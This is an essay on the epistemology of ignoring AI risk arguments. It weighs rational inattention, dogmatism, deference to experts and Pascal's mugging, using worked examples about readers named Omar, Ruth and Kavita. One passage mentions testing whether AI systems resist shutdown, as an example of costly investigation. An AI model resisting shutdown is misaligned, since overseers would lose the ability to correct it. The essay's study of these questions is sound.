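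Campaigning has an expected value of −10 hours (0.01 × 1,000 − 20) given what he knows now, so he does nothing. He would campaign only if the probability were above 2% (20 ÷ 1,000).

Omar could spend ten hours reading a book that makes the case. He thinks he would find the case strong with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. His overall chance of finding it strong is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.75%. If he did, his probability for the claim would rise from 1% to 0.008 ÷ 0.0575, or about 14%, and he would campaign. If he found it weak, his probability would fall to about 0.2%, and he wouldn't campaign. The table shows f(j, k), in hours, for each act and result.

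| | Finds the case strong | Finds the case weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 6.85 | −16.85 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Omar chooses now, the best total he can get is 0. If he reads first, he can take the larger figure in each column, which gives 6.85 + 0. The reading is therefore worth 6.85 hours, but it takes ten, so he should skip it. Even a ten-hour reading that always gave the right answer would be worth only 0.01 × 980, or 9.8 hours.

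A two-hour summary is a better use of his time. Suppose he would find it strong with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. It is less reliable than the book, and it is worth 0.01 × 0.7 × 1,000 − 20 × 0.106, or 4.88 hours. That is more than the two hours it takes, so he should read it. If he finds it strong, his estimate rises to 6.6%, and he should start campaigning without reading the book, which would then be worth only about 4.8 hours to him. (This treats the summary and the book as independent tests. Because they present the same argument, the book would probably add even less.)

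The value of reading the book depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe a person starts with. Below about 0.13%, the book is worth nothing, because even a strong case would leave Omar under the 2% at which he would campaign. It is worth most, 14.7 hours, to someone who starts at exactly 2% and could decide either way. Above about 9%, it is again worth nothing, because Omar would campaign whatever he found. With these payoffs, the ten hours are well spent only for people who start between about 1.4% and 4.2%. Ruth, the retired chemist, gave catastrophe a 0.1% chance until she worked out that her own view of the unread report committed her to 2%. If she faced Omar's choice, that correction would move her from a probability at which she should ignore the book to the one at which reading it is worth most.

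For an official with 100 times as much to gain and to lose, reading the same book is worth 685 hours. The official should act at the same 2% threshold and would draw the same conclusions from the book, but a mistake matters more. Ten hours of reading would be worthwhile even at a prior of 0.14%.

Omar's calculation is also only as good as the values he puts into it. Clifford's shipowner, who expected to collect the insurance if his ship sank, might have worked out that an inspection wasn't worth the money. His inattention could have been rational if he counted only his own gains and losses, but he would still have been to blame for the deaths. A critic who wants to be excused because reading wasn't worth the time has to count what the answer is worth to other people his choices affect.

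### Sims's model

Omar had only two things to read. In the model that the economist Christopher Sims developed in 2003, people can divide their attention in any way, but processing more information uses more of their capacity. Sims (2006) explains in *Rational Inattention* that the model concerns freely available information that people may not use because their capacity to process it is limited. For instance, a private investor can find a vast amount of information about individual companies in newspapers and online at almost no cost, but probably doesn't use all of it.

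A person in the model doesn't know the state of the world, x, and has to choose an act, y. He first decides which signals to receive about x, in other words what to look at and how closely, and then takes the act that seems best given the signal he gets. It would be a waste of attention to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same act, so in the best plan each act goes with a single signal, and y can stand for both. The best plan maximises

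E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x)

The first term is expected utility, and λ is the price of a unit of information. I(y; x) is the mutual information between y and x, which measures how much the person can expect the signal to reduce his uncertainty:

I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)], where H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(x) is the entropy of x, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A claim with a 1% chance of being true has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, because "false" is already a very good guess. On average, Omar's book would remove 0.027 bits of that uncertainty and the summary 0.015. The book is more informative, but it would take him about 375 hours per bit, compared with about 137 for the summary.

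When the person has only a few acts to choose from, the solution has a simple form. The probability of taking act i in state x is proportional to

P(i) × 2^(U(i, x)/λ)

where P(i) is how often the person takes that act overall. If information is cheap, the second factor dominates, and people nearly always do what suits the state they are in. If it is expensive, that factor is close to 1 for every act, and people mostly do what they usually do. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, a high enough price or a strong enough prior can lead a person to consider only one act. With Omar's figures this happens at about 540 hours per bit. Above that price, he should do nothing about AI whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and he wouldn't be using his attention badly.

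The model supports much of the critics' reply. A person can ignore an argument and miss something true and important as a result, yet have made no mistake in deciding what to read. But the model also implies that people should pay more attention when the stakes are higher, when information takes less effort to acquire, and when they are less certain of the answer. A critic can't fairly cite it to justify ignoring a clear one-page summary on a question that matters a great deal to his work.

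The model doesn't cover everything people might mean by "looking into" AI risk, though. Sims separates processing information that already exists from costly investigation. A clinical trial of a new drug and a look outside to check for rain each yield one bit if the two possible answers are equally likely in advance, but the trial costs far more. Reading a summary of the AI risk argument is processing, while testing whether real AI systems resist shutdown is investigation, which hardly any critic can be expected to do.

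Rational inattention can also harm other people. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it helps explain why individuals and policymakers prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics. They also describe "attention discrimination" in hiring, which makes existing discrimination worse. An employer who expects little of applicants from some group may barely read their CVs, overlook the good ones, and so never learn that the expectation was wrong. A critic with a low opinion of AI risk arguments could be stuck in the same way. That opinion may make it reasonable to skip each argument, but it lasts because the critic doesn't read them.

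### Ignoring without disbelieving

Someone who pays no attention to an argument learns nothing from it, and so keeps their prior. If Omar gave the claim a 1% chance before he decided to skip the book, he should still give it a 1% chance afterwards. He may therefore ignore the argument because his attention is limited, but ignoring it gives him no new reason to confidently reject its conclusion.

Ignoring a claim and rejecting it are easy to confuse because they often look the same. Omar, who gives the claim a 1% chance, and a neighbour who is sure it is nonsense will both skip the book and stay out of the campaign. But if the campaign needed only five hours of help and would do the same good, Omar should take part without reading anything, because 0.01 × 1,000 is more than 5. His neighbour should still refuse. If Omar also refused because he had "already decided" the claim wasn't worth his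 time, he would be mistaking his decision not to read about it for evidence that it is false.

Some people have good reasons to confidently reject an argument before reading it. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual motion machine can reject them unopened because the evidence for the laws of thermodynamics is overwhelming. That evidence also makes her prior so low that reading the plans would waste her time. Her busy schedule is not part of her justification for rejecting them. A critic of AI risk arguments could be in the same position if he had comparably good evidence, but not if he chose a very low prior to avoid the reading.

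### Dividing effort between questions

Begby (2024) argues in *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems* that whether a belief is justified depends on how well a person has divided limited effort among all the questions they have to deal with. He rejects the common idea that a justified belief must fit the evidence available to a person, whether or not they have collected it. There is always more available evidence than anyone could collect, and pursuing some of it means neglecting the rest. On this view, a busy critic could be justified in their belief about AI risk, as well as permitted to ignore the arguments.

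Begby's best example is the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.74 arc seconds, about twice the Newtonian figure. Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson organised expeditions to Príncipe and Brazil to measure it. The results broadly favoured Einstein, but several cameras were out of focus and some measurements were closer to Newton's figure. Eddington and Dyson could have tried again at the next convenient eclipse, but they decided the results were good enough and that scientists had better uses for their resources. Begby thinks they decided well and remained justified in believing the theory, even though they knowingly passed up evidence that might have counted against it.

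He proposes expected informativeness as a guide to dividing effort. This depends on how likely an inquiry is to find the evidence it seeks, and on how many of a person's other beliefs that evidence would change. By this standard, even people who think inquiry into AI catastrophe will probably come to nothing have some reason to pursue it, because if they became convinced, they would have to rethink a great deal, from pensions to climate policy. But many other inquiries could also change a great many beliefs, and some are much more likely to produce a clear answer.

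Begby's account doesn't justify a critic in rejecting the AI risk argument just because he spends his time on more promising questions. Begby adds that nobody is justified in believing something unless they have put enough effort into finding out whether it is true. Eddington and Dyson had strong theoretical reasons and a set of photographs, while the critic may be relying on a film trailer. Begby also allows that a person can be justified in relying on a belief for one inquiry and lose that justification when the belief becomes the main subject. While improving her image compression algorithm, Inés can take it for granted that AI won't destroy the world, but she can't do so in a lecture on whether it will.

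The oddest consequence of this view, which Begby accepts, is that two people could put the same effort into a question and only one of them be justified, because the other had more time to spare. Suppose two critics have each read the same poor article about AI, and one has three jobs while the other is on holiday. It is natural to blame the busy one less for not reading more, but much harder to see how having three jobs could make his belief better supported. An evidentialist would say that the jobs excuse his failure to inquire but leave his belief as weak as the other critic's, and this seems right.

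Begby's main argument against evidentialism is that people often can't tell what their evidence is worth without inquiring further. In July 2020, Florida's health department reported that more than 30% of the past week's Covid tests on under-18s were positive, about twice the adult rate. Until then the evidence had suggested that the virus spread less easily among the young. A coding error had left out many negative results, and the next week's figure was 13.4%. Begby thinks an evidentialist would have had to abandon the earlier belief as soon as the report came out, when the sensible response was to check the report. But everything people already knew about Covid in children was evidence too, and it made the figure suspicious from the start. An evidentialist could therefore have kept the belief, perhaps with less confidence, while somebody checked the report. A critic who comes across a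 surprising claim about AI can do the same.

### Knowing what to ignore

The psychologists Anastasia Kozyreva, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig, with the education researcher Sam Wineburg, argued in 2023 that people online need to learn "critical ignoring", or deliberately choosing what to ignore and where to spend their limited attention. They recommend removing distractions, not answering trolls, and "lateral reading", which is leaving an unfamiliar page to check other sources about whoever produced it. In an earlier experiment by Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged the reliability of websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it, and were often misled by features such as official-looking logos. The fact-checkers left almost at once to check other sources, and they reached better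 conclusions in a fraction of the time.

This is good evidence that careful reading can be the wrong way to begin. But lateral reading mainly tests sources, and an unreliable person can make a sound argument, so it is more useful for deciding whether to read a book than for judging whether the book is right.

A person can judge whether an argument is worth attention without giving it full attention. This answers the sceptical objection that the judgement is circular because it already requires attending to the argument. In Sims's model, people decide what to look at using what they already expect to find, much as Omar put a value on the book before opening it. They can also improve those expectations with a screening signal, a low-effort check that gives some indication of whether a closer look would be worthwhile.

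Suppose Omar meets forty alarming claims a year, each with a prior of one in a thousand and the same payoffs as before. At that prior, neither the book nor the summary is worth anything to him. But he can spend six minutes checking whether independent specialists take a claim seriously, which we can assume they do for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If they don't, the probability that the claim is true falls to about one in 9,000, and he can ignore it. If they do, the probability rises to about 0.9%, and a two-hour summary becomes worth about 4.1 hours. On average, the six-minute check is worth 13 minutes. Omar would spend four hours a year on checks and about eight on summaries of the four or so claims that pass, compared with 400 hours if he read a book on every claim.

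The check itself takes attention, so one could ask how Omar knew it was worth six minutes. At some point he has to rely on habit, because working out whether to look would take longer than looking. But people receive many screening signals without any effort, such as when a colleague mentions that the argument is better than it sounds, or when they see a headline about a survey. Once a person has noticed such a signal, taking it into account requires almost no further effort. Critics who say they ignore alarming claims as a policy therefore still have to give these signals weight.

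Omar's screen would miss one true claim in ten. It would also fail badly if the specialists he consulted were just repeating one another, or had never looked at the claim themselves. It can also help to check whether the claim's supporters have a good record on similar questions, whether they give a mechanism or only a conclusion, and whether informed opponents dispute a particular premise or merely the tone. Each check takes minutes, though none is reliable alone.

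On such a screen, AI risk arguments do better than most alarming claims. The level of concern in surveys of AI researchers would be surprising if the arguments had no merit. But many of those researchers barely know the arguments, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew them well and still thought the risk very low. A newcomer who averaged these signals might reach an estimate almost anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to several per cent, depending on the method. With Omar's payoffs, a two-hour summary is worth reading for anyone whose estimate is between about 0.6% and 5%, so a good many newcomers should read one, and far fewer should go on to a book.

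## Refusing an argument because it might mislead

Omar could have a reason to refuse even a free two-minute summary of the AI risk argument if he thinks he is easy to persuade and that a clever argument for a false conclusion would leave him worse informed. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to people who expect to respond sensibly to what they read. If this defence works, even a critic who has time to read the argument can leave it unread.

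The risk of being misled may be a better reason for some critics to refuse an argument than for others. Omar, an accountant, knows little about AI and has no idea what specialists think of the risk. Ruth, the retired chemist, also knows little about AI, but she knows that specialists she trusts disagree. Kavita, a professor of machine learning, has trained neural networks for twenty years and thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy.

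### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument for ignoring all evidence against anything one knows. Suppose Jo has just parked her car at work.

1. Jo knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
3. So Jo knows that any such evidence is misleading.
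4. If misleading evidence influences her, she will lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all to avoid that.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence that the car isn't there influence her.

Her reliable colleague Doug then tells her he saw a tow truck taking away a car just like hers. Step 5 implies that she should ignore Doug, the phone call from the towing company and the empty parking space. That conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong, so philosophers call the argument the dogmatism paradox.

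Gilbert Harman replied in 1973 that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Once Doug has spoken, Jo may no longer know that her car is in the car park, in which case she no longer knows that his report is misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, most epistemologists accepted this reply.

It works less well against people who avoid the evidence altogether. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes Kripke's later comment that he was talking about a resolution "to be made in advance". If Jo sees Doug coming and hides in a cupboard, she never hears his report, so it can't take away her knowledge. A critic who deletes a summary unread does something similar. But Jo already has some evidence if she sees that Doug looks worried, and so does the critic if a trusted specialist has recommended the summary.

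Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects step 3. In one of his examples, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also knows that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, she couldn't reasonably dismiss this as misleading. So she knows about the exam but isn't in a position to know that all evidence against it would mislead her. This fits how sensible people behave, but the drawback is that step 3 seems to follow from steps 1 and 2 by very simple logic.

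*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts the conclusion, at least for people who have knowledge and care only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It also distinguishes two senses of "should". In one sense, a dying woman should drink from a cup that contains a cure, even if she has no idea that it does. Similarly, if a critic knows that there will be no AI catastrophe, ignoring arguments to the contrary might protect a true belief. But he can't defend himself this way unless he can tell that he has knowledge and not just a firm opinion. Critics who are wrong will feel just as entitled to ignore the arguments.

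### Fantl on arguments with no visible flaw

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends a more moderate dogmatism. He grants that counterarguments sometimes destroy knowledge, but thinks they often don't, even when people can't find anything wrong with them. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. A murderer may have no idea how someone else's fingerprints got onto the weapon, but he still knows that he is the killer.

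Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. On controversial subjects, clever people are always trying to construct such arguments, often with methods that laypeople can't assess. A layperson who knows something controversial should therefore expect that there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it. Encountering one shouldn't surprise her much, and Fantl thinks it is often too weak as evidence to destroy her knowledge. For example, someone who knows that vaccines don't cause autism still knows it after a campaigner shows her a statistical analysis that she can't fault.

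Fantl argues that engaging with an argument open-mindedly requires being willing to become less confident in one's own view if one can't find the flaw. Someone who knows that the argument's conclusion is false usually shouldn't be willing to do this, because she would be moving towards a falsehood. She could engage closed-mindedly, but in many situations this would mean pretending to listen or making a harmful view look respectable. Fantl concludes that people often shouldn't engage at all with arguments whose conclusions they know to be false, even if they are well qualified and have plenty of time.

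The philosopher Heather Battaly also thinks that closed-mindedness can be acceptable. She defines it as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She thinks it is usually a vice, but that it may be a virtue in people who already know the truth and are surrounded by falsehoods, because engaging with those falsehoods would probably make their beliefs worse. Like Fantl's defence, hers applies to people who already have knowledge.

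If they do have it, Fantl's view is more lenient towards amateurs than experts. Omar could easily miss the flaw in a bad technical argument about neural networks, so he learns very little from failing to find one. Kavita is much less likely to miss it, so she has more reason to change her mind if she can't find a flaw. But she may be an amateur about other parts of the AI risk argument, since training neural networks doesn't teach anyone much about whether agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

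### What an AI critic would have to know

Probably no critic knows that there will be no AI catastrophe. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median chance of about one in 830. Many philosophers think that someone with one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, though she can be very confident that it will. If those philosophers are right, the sceptics don't know that there will be no catastrophe either.

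A critic who claims to know only that the risk is tiny still needs to explain how they know. The woman with the lottery ticket knows that her chance of winning is tiny because she knows how many tickets there are. Nobody can count anything comparable for AI, and well-informed people's estimates of the risk run from effectively zero to more than one in four.

Critics can know narrower claims. Omar knows that the chatbot on his phone won't kill everyone this afternoon, and he can probably know that "AI 2027" won't come true in every detail. He could therefore ignore an argument that it will. But the AI risk argument is about more capable systems that don't yet exist, so he can't dismiss it because he knows these things.

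Ruth's problem is that people she respects disagree with her. Some philosophers hold that disagreement should make people less confident, but Fantl points out that even they usually allow exceptions. David Christensen, for instance, requires people to move towards an opponent's view only if they have good reason to think the opponent is as well informed as they are and as likely to have reasoned well. A historian can therefore stay confident when Holocaust deniers disagree, but Ruth can't use the same exception, because the specialists who take the risk seriously know more about AI than she does and she would normally trust their judgment.

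Kavita might say she settled the question long ago. Fantl discusses a similar example by Nathan Ballantyne, in which someone thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago but has been too busy to follow it since. A quick search now turns up hundreds of potentially relevant articles and books. Ballantyne thinks the old belief is no longer rational in many such cases, while Fantl is more optimistic. Suppose Kavita concluded in 2011 that human-level AI was centuries away. Since then, papers have appeared that she hasn't read, and she has watched systems in her own field do things she would have thought impossible. Even if her conclusion counted as knowledge in 2011, it probably no longer does.

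Knowledge would be just as hard to establish for a proponent who is certain of doom and refuses to read Pinker.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

People who don't know that an argument is wrong can still doubt their ability to judge it. Alexander defends this kind of doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. It finally helped him to read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. He would prefer not to hear even a good argument that historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age.

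He gives a Bayesian reason for this policy. If false arguments are just as likely to convince him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, so he should keep his prior. In his calculation about the ten-hour book, Omar assumed he was a better judge than this, with an 80% chance of finding the case strong if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If both figures are 80%, his estimate stays at 1% whatever he thinks of the book. Even if the second figure is 40%, finding the case strong would raise his estimate only to 1.98%, just below the 2% at which he would start campaigning, so reading the book would have no practical value to him even if it took no time.

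In those cases reading would be useless but harmless. It would do harm if Omar couldn't help believing a convincing book. Suppose the book would persuade him 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, and he would then campaign. On his present evidence, campaigning would lose him 10 hours on average, so he should expect to lose 8 hours (0.8 × 10) from campaigning if he reads the book, plus the time spent reading. If Omar knows this about himself, he has a good reason not to read it.

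However, he has no reason to become more dismissive. His estimate should stay at 1%, and a brilliant essay arguing that AI is safe shouldn't change it either. People also often get their priors from whoever happens to be around them. Alexander says most people protect themselves by refusing to accept anything that sounds "weird", and he admits that in some circles this includes the claim that astrology doesn't work.

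Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people don't follow it, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Kavita would find it hard to claim that she can't judge arguments about machine learning, since judging them is part of her job. Omar can claim that, but he then needs someone else whose judgment he can rely on.

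### Deferring to experts

In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2022) argues that people get much of their knowledge by deferring to others, and that this is a rational response to higher-order evidence. He thinks that people who deny climate change are mostly responding to such evidence too, but that theirs comes from unreliable sources. He compares them to a traveller who reasons well but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with the map from the tourist office.

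If Levy is right, many people who dismiss AI risk arguments may have an excuse. Inés, who repeated an eminent colleague's mistake in her lecture, is much like the traveller. But the excuse depends on having no reason to suspect the map, and Inés lost that excuse when a student told her about the mistake.

Millar goes further in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*. He argues that when scientists clearly agree about something, laypeople have an epistemic duty not to expose themselves unnecessarily to articles, videos and lectures that deny it. Experts have no such duty, he thinks, because they know enough to notice the mistakes.

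Millar's case depends on psychological evidence that false claims affect people even when they are careful. In one experiment, people read statements about a crime, some of them labelled as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Those who had to do another task at the same time recommended harsher sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. In a 2018 version, people tended to treat such statements as true even without a distraction. In another study, people who read a statement three times over two weeks rated it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, although the researchers had warned them that its source was unreliable. Corrections help, but in one set of experiments their benefits had mostly disappeared after three days.

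The evidence gives laypeople a good reason to be careful about what they read, but Millar's conclusion doesn't cover AI risk, because he limits it to subjects on which the vast majority of relevant scientists agree. One of his examples is climate change, where over 95% of the peer-reviewed papers that take a position agree that people are causing it. Levy likewise chose climate change, evolution and vaccines as his main examples because experts agree about them. The survey by Grace and colleagues shows that AI researchers are much more divided, so neither a critic who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero nor a proponent who thinks it likely can claim that most experts agree.

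According to Millar, Levy took a stronger position in 2006, holding that on controversial questions laypeople shouldn't read material that conflicts with what they already believe. Omar would have to avoid books that warn of catastrophe and a worried neighbour would have to avoid Pinker, so both would keep the opinions they started with. As Millar points out, climate sceptics would have to avoid the reports of climate scientists. Millar's own rule depends on what experts agree about, not on what the reader already believes.

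Millar's evidence does suggest that Omar should choose his reading carefully. He would do better to read a short summary of both sides than a book by a gifted advocate of either. If he has already read several columns that call fear of AI a cult, he should remember that repetition may have made the claim seem more plausible than it is. Millar would be harder on Kavita, because he thinks an expert who never considers dissenting work by other experts is dogmatic.

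### When the experts disagree

Deferring to experts saves people from judging an argument themselves. But if the experts disagree, Ruth has to decide which to believe, and that is hard to do well without looking at their reasons. She could pick the ones who agree with her, but then she would be relying on her own opinion, which she was trying to avoid.

She could also take an average. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often prefer, gives about 1.7%. Ruth has no obvious way to choose between these methods, whose answers differ by a factor of six, but neither answer supports her confident rejection. To keep the ordinary average below 0.3%, she would have to give the concerned group less than 1% of the weight.

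It isn't clear who the relevant experts are. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many barely know the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters are good at predicting events over a few years, but nobody can yet check their forecasts for 2100. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Similarly, most professional theologians believe in God, and an atheist wouldn't think that this settles the matter.

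Ruth can still learn from the disagreement by finding out whether the two sides dispute the same premise and whether either has answered the other's main objection. She would have to read a little from both sides, which is close to what premise 3 of the charge requires. If she would rather not, she can suspend judgment, since disagreement among experts is a good reason not to have a settled view.

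Kavita is one of the experts, but if she and colleagues who haven't read the arguments defer to each other, their agreement is very weak evidence. Laypeople who count her as a sceptical expert will assume she has looked into the question.

### The courtier's reply

Critics often resent being told to read more before they are allowed an opinion. In 2006 some reviewers complained that Richard Dawkins had attacked religion in *The God Delusion* without knowing much theology. The biologist PZ Myers answered by imagining a courtier who defends the naked emperor of Hans Christian Andersen's story by complaining that the emperor's critic hasn't read the learned works on imperial boots and hats. Myers called this kind of complaint the "courtier's reply". His point was that someone who can see that the emperor is naked doesn't need to study writings about his clothes.

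Myers was right that people who reject the starting point of a literature don't have to master everything that others have built on it. An astronomer can reject astrology without learning to cast a horoscope. Suppose a critic denies that developers will ever build AI systems that are better than people at research, planning and persuasion. Telling him to read about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise such systems, would be a courtier's reply.

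But the critic in Myers's story has at least looked at the emperor. A critic of the AI risk argument also has to know its starting point and have some reason to reject it. Pinker's remark about a "lust for domination" fails this test. If proponents have defended the premise he rejects in writing, he should look at that defence too.

Some people think that accusing others of making the courtier's reply is a way of dodging criticism. It can be, if a critic does it whenever someone corrects him. A fair test is whether the person recommending a book says what in it answers the objection. For example, someone who says only "You haven't read Bostrom" is making a courtier's reply. If he adds that Bostrom's paperclip machine seeks power without any lust for it, the critic has to address that point whether or not he reads the book.

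Kavita is in the best position to use Myers's defence. If her own research gives her good reason to think that AI will stop improving well short of human ability, she can reject the argument at its first sentence and needn't read about the others. Omar has only a hunch that machines can't be that clever, which is much weaker evidence than seeing that a man is naked. Ruth's experts disagree about the starting point, so she can't treat it as obviously false. But if that is the only premise she doubts, she can read the part of the sixty-page report that defends it and skip the rest.

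## Whether catastrophic stakes create a duty to investigate

Proponents often think that the size of the possible loss settles whether critics should look into AI risk. If there is any real chance that AI will kill everyone, an afternoon's reading seems a trivial price for finding out more. The argument from stakes goes roughly like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
2. Even a small probability of an enormous loss is a large expected loss.
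3. Investigating the risk takes little effort and might help to prevent the loss.
4. People ought to take easy steps that might help to prevent a large expected loss.

So people ought to investigate.

A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. But Ruth, the retired chemist, can't save 8,000 lives by reading a report. Her reason to read it depends on how likely her reading is to make a difference, and nobody knows that even roughly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and that if one is coming, one more informed person has a one in a billion chance of preventing it. Informing Ruth then saves 0.08 lives on average (0.01 × 8 billion ÷ 1 billion), which is an excellent use of an afternoon. If her chance of preventing it is one in a trillion, the figure falls to 0.00008, and she could easily find a better use for the time.

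Bengio makes the more modest claim that some risks would be so catastrophic that they need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". This is hard to dispute as a claim about society, which can have some people check these risks, just as it has inspectors check bridges. But it doesn't follow that each person must check them.

### Pascal's mugging

A more basic problem with the argument from stakes is that anyone can claim the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a compact way of writing huge numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in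 a trillion trillion, the expected number of deaths is far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

Giving bizarre claims very low probabilities does little to offset their stakes. One common formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. But a program needs only a few more symbols to describe a vastly larger number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

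In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Blaise Pascal many times over if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal, the philosopher who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, refuses. He puts the chance that the mugger would return ten times the money at one in 1,000, but thinks it much less likely that he would return 2,000 times as much.

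The mugger then says that he has magic powers, and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In Bostrom's story, the mugger can succeed with a finite reward because Pascal names a probability before hearing the offer.

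A stranger could demand attention in the same way. Suppose someone emails Omar, the accountant, a 300-page manuscript and tells him that a billion people will die unless he reads it. If Omar isn't persuaded, the sender can claim a higher death toll. A person who accepted the argument from stakes without further conditions would have to read whatever was sent by the people willing to make the most extreme claims. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the problem would get worse once others learned that the tactic worked.

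### Lower probabilities for larger claims

One repair is to lower the probability of a claim as its stakes rise, as Pascal did when the mugger was offering only money. People who want something have a reason to exaggerate, and they can name a bigger number just as easily as a smaller one. If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason for such a penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which the archived Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* cites. Roughly, a claim that one person can decide the fate of a great many others should start out very improbable. If eight billion lives depend on a single decision, at most one person in eight billion can make it. Before hearing any evidence, Omar should therefore give at most a one in eight billion chance that he is that person, so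 the expected number of lives that depend on him is at most one.

This penalty works well against the mugger and the sender of the manuscript. It works much less well against the AI risk argument, because proponents don't say that everything depends on Omar. The penalty gives him good reason to doubt that he could prevent a catastrophe alone, but not to doubt that one will happen. Similarly, the fact that eight billion people live on Earth doesn't make an asteroid less likely to be on course for it.

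A broader penalty on everything large would create other problems. Yudkowsky considered treating hypotheses as less likely if simulating them would take a huge amount of computation. He called this a hack and asked whether he should then think that galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", since a backdrop would take less computation.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another repair is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this approach and suggests that very small probabilities may violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, but admits that the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. Most people seem to follow a rule like this when, for example, they take no precautions against being hit by a meteorite.

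Ignoring every risk below some threshold can mean ignoring a large risk made up of many small ones. Suppose a factory has a one in two million chance each day of poisoning the town's water, and its manager ignores any risk below one in a million. He will ignore it every day for 30 years, even though the total risk over that time is about 0.5%. He could add up the daily risks, but then he would need a rule for which risks to add together, and it is hard to find one that isn't also arbitrary. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that justifies refusing Pascal's mugger without some other strange result.

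Critics of the AI risk argument often compare it to Pascal's wager. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so preventing extinction would always outrank everything else. They are right that nobody should argue this way, but Bengio answers that he doesn't need to. Losses can be unacceptable without being infinite, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome, far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspect.

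Bengio has the stronger argument here. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on an effective altruism wiki, notes that people sometimes use the term for any case with high stakes, although it also requires a tiny probability. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at about one in 830 by the end. That is not small enough to ignore, since people wear seat belts on journeys where the risk is no greater.

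However, the chance that one reader makes a difference may well be tiny, and some proponents of the argument from stakes multiply it by the number of people who might ever live. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who uses similar reasoning to try to get Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. Proponents would therefore do better to leave future generations out of the argument. The eight billion people alive today are enough to support it, and a reader's small chance of helping them is more like a voter's chance of deciding an election than like the chance the mugger offers.

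### Looking is cheaper than acting

A proponent of the AI risk argument can say that people need much less evidence to investigate a claim than to act on it. The most natural reply to Pascal's mugger, for example, is to ask for a demonstration, such as turning a stone into bread, before Pascal considers handing over his wallet. Similarly, a critic can read a summary of the AI risk argument without agreeing to ban anything or give anyone money, and loses two hours if the summary is bad.

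This is correct for a single claim but fails when there are many. A person with a language model could write a thousand alarming letters in a day, each naming different victims. Investigating them at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Even six minutes each would take 100 hours. The mugger can use up people's time even if nobody gives him money, and he can always send more letters.

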